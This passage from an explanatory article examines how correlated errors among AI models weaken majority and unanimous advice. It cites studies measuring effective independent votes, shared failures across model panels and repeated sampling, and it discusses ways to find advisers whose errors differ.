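| 4–1 | 93% | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 5–0 | 99% | 88% | 67% | 65% |

People followed larger margins more often, which makes sense. But disagreement itself also made them less likely to follow the majority. If the advisers are independent, a 3–2 vote is as strong evidence as one adviser's opinion, yet people followed it less often in every task. Similarly, they followed a 4–1 vote less often than a 3–0 vote.

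This reaction may be reasonable, because a close vote can indicate a hard case, on which each adviser is right less than 70% of the time. After 3–2 votes, participants' accuracy did not improve significantly in any task, and their confidence fell in the income and reoffending tasks.

When all three advisers agreed, by contrast, participants became more confident and seldom rejected wrong advice. In the income task, participants whose first answer was right kept it only 21% of the time when all three advisers were wrong, compared with 60% when one of the three agreed with them. Tsuchiya and Baba call this over-reliance, but the unanimous panels were usually right, so following them generally helped. Participants judging car prices in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* responded to matching verdicts in the same way.

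In a second study, another 88 participants saw three advisers with human faces, names and a conversational style. This didn't significantly change their accuracy or how often they followed the advice.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Real AI models are far from independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of the 1,000 questions, the answer that 100 people chose most often counted as right.

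Kohli measured how strongly each pair of models' errors went together, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for identical errors. The average correlation was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation),

where k is the number of models. For nine models, this is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. However many models one adds, the result stays below 1/0.391, or about 2.6, unless the new ones are less correlated.

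The majority answer of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time. If their errors had been independent, it would have been right about 94% of the time, even allowing for some questions being harder than others. All nine models agreed on 319 questions, and their shared answer was wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent models.

Some of these questions have no clear answer, so the models may have shared a reasonable reading that most people rejected. This can explain at most part of the result, because the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed. In another test, where models chose the better of two responses, they were worth 2.0 votes.

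The best single model scored 71.8%, about the same as the panel, and in the other tests the best model beat the panel. But someone who can't judge the models doesn't know which is best. The nine models averaged 67.5%, so the panel was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than a model picked at random would be on average.

More recent models share errors too. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All the models failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), so no method of choosing among their answers, such as voting, could have got those right. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only 2.3%, so pairwise correlations can understate how often all models fail together. However, 17 is a small number, and mistakes in the answer key or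 the automatic marking would also look like shared failures.

Asking one model repeatedly gives even less protection. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests in which models answered each graduate-level science question 50 times. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and that answer was wrong on 48% of those. Repetition shows which answer a model usually gives, so if that answer is wrong, more repetitions make a wrong majority more likely.

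### What unanimous advice is worth

Suppose every adviser is right 80% of the time. In 40% of cases they all rely on the same source and give the same answer, and in the rest they judge independently. The correlation between any two advisers' errors is then 0.40, close to Kohli's average.

| Advisers | Majority right, independent | Majority right, correlated | Unanimous answer right, independent | Unanimous answer right, correlated |
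|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 86% | 98.5% | 88% |
| 5 | 94% | 89% | 99.9% | 87% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 92% | over 99.999% | 80% |

When advisers' errors are correlated, unanimous agreement becomes less reassuring as the number of advisers grows. Twenty advisers who are each right 80% of the time would almost never all agree if they judged independently. If they do all agree, they have almost certainly relied on the same source, so their answer is no more reliable than one adviser's.

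Real models don't switch so neatly between copying and independence, so the exact figures depend on this simple set-up. But the last column shows how unanimous advice from many models can be wrong far more often than users expect. Sasahara and colleagues argue that, after allowing for easy questions and unequal abilities, a panel's members probably share errors if they disagree less often than independent advisers of the same accuracy would.

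### Finding advisers with different errors

Combining models from different companies seems to help only a little. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.44 between two models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones. The most strongly correlated pair, Claude and Gemini (0.60), came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to agree more when they are both wrong, so better models may not solve the problem either.

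Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a lower correlation may achieve so little. If two models each accept a share e of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is r, the share of false claims that both accept is

e² + r × e × (1 − e).

If two AI models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% of false claims are accepted by both. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using models that each accept 15% of false claims lowers it to 6.8%.

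Gorbett and colleagues found a similar result with 15 openly available models. They trained simple classifiers on each model's internal activity to predict whether a claim was true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both classified as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

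People's errors may be more varied than those of AI models. Kohli estimated that ten people answering the same questions were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three AI models that forecast 568 events had an average correlation of 0.77. The study gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from other research, and because an event nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong at the same time.

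This is some reason to ask another person rather than another model, as in the confirmation tree, if the person is good enough at the task. In five of the six datasets in Berger and colleagues' earlier paper, people's judgements were more like each other's than like the AI's, so a group that already has several people may gain more from adding an AI than from adding another person.

Users who can't judge the answers can still catch some shared errors by asking each question in two opposite forms. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of asking whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and, separately, whether it is larger. If two models say yes to both questions, they have accepted the same false claim. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted in their written answers.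 It can't catch the rest, because a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is consistent.
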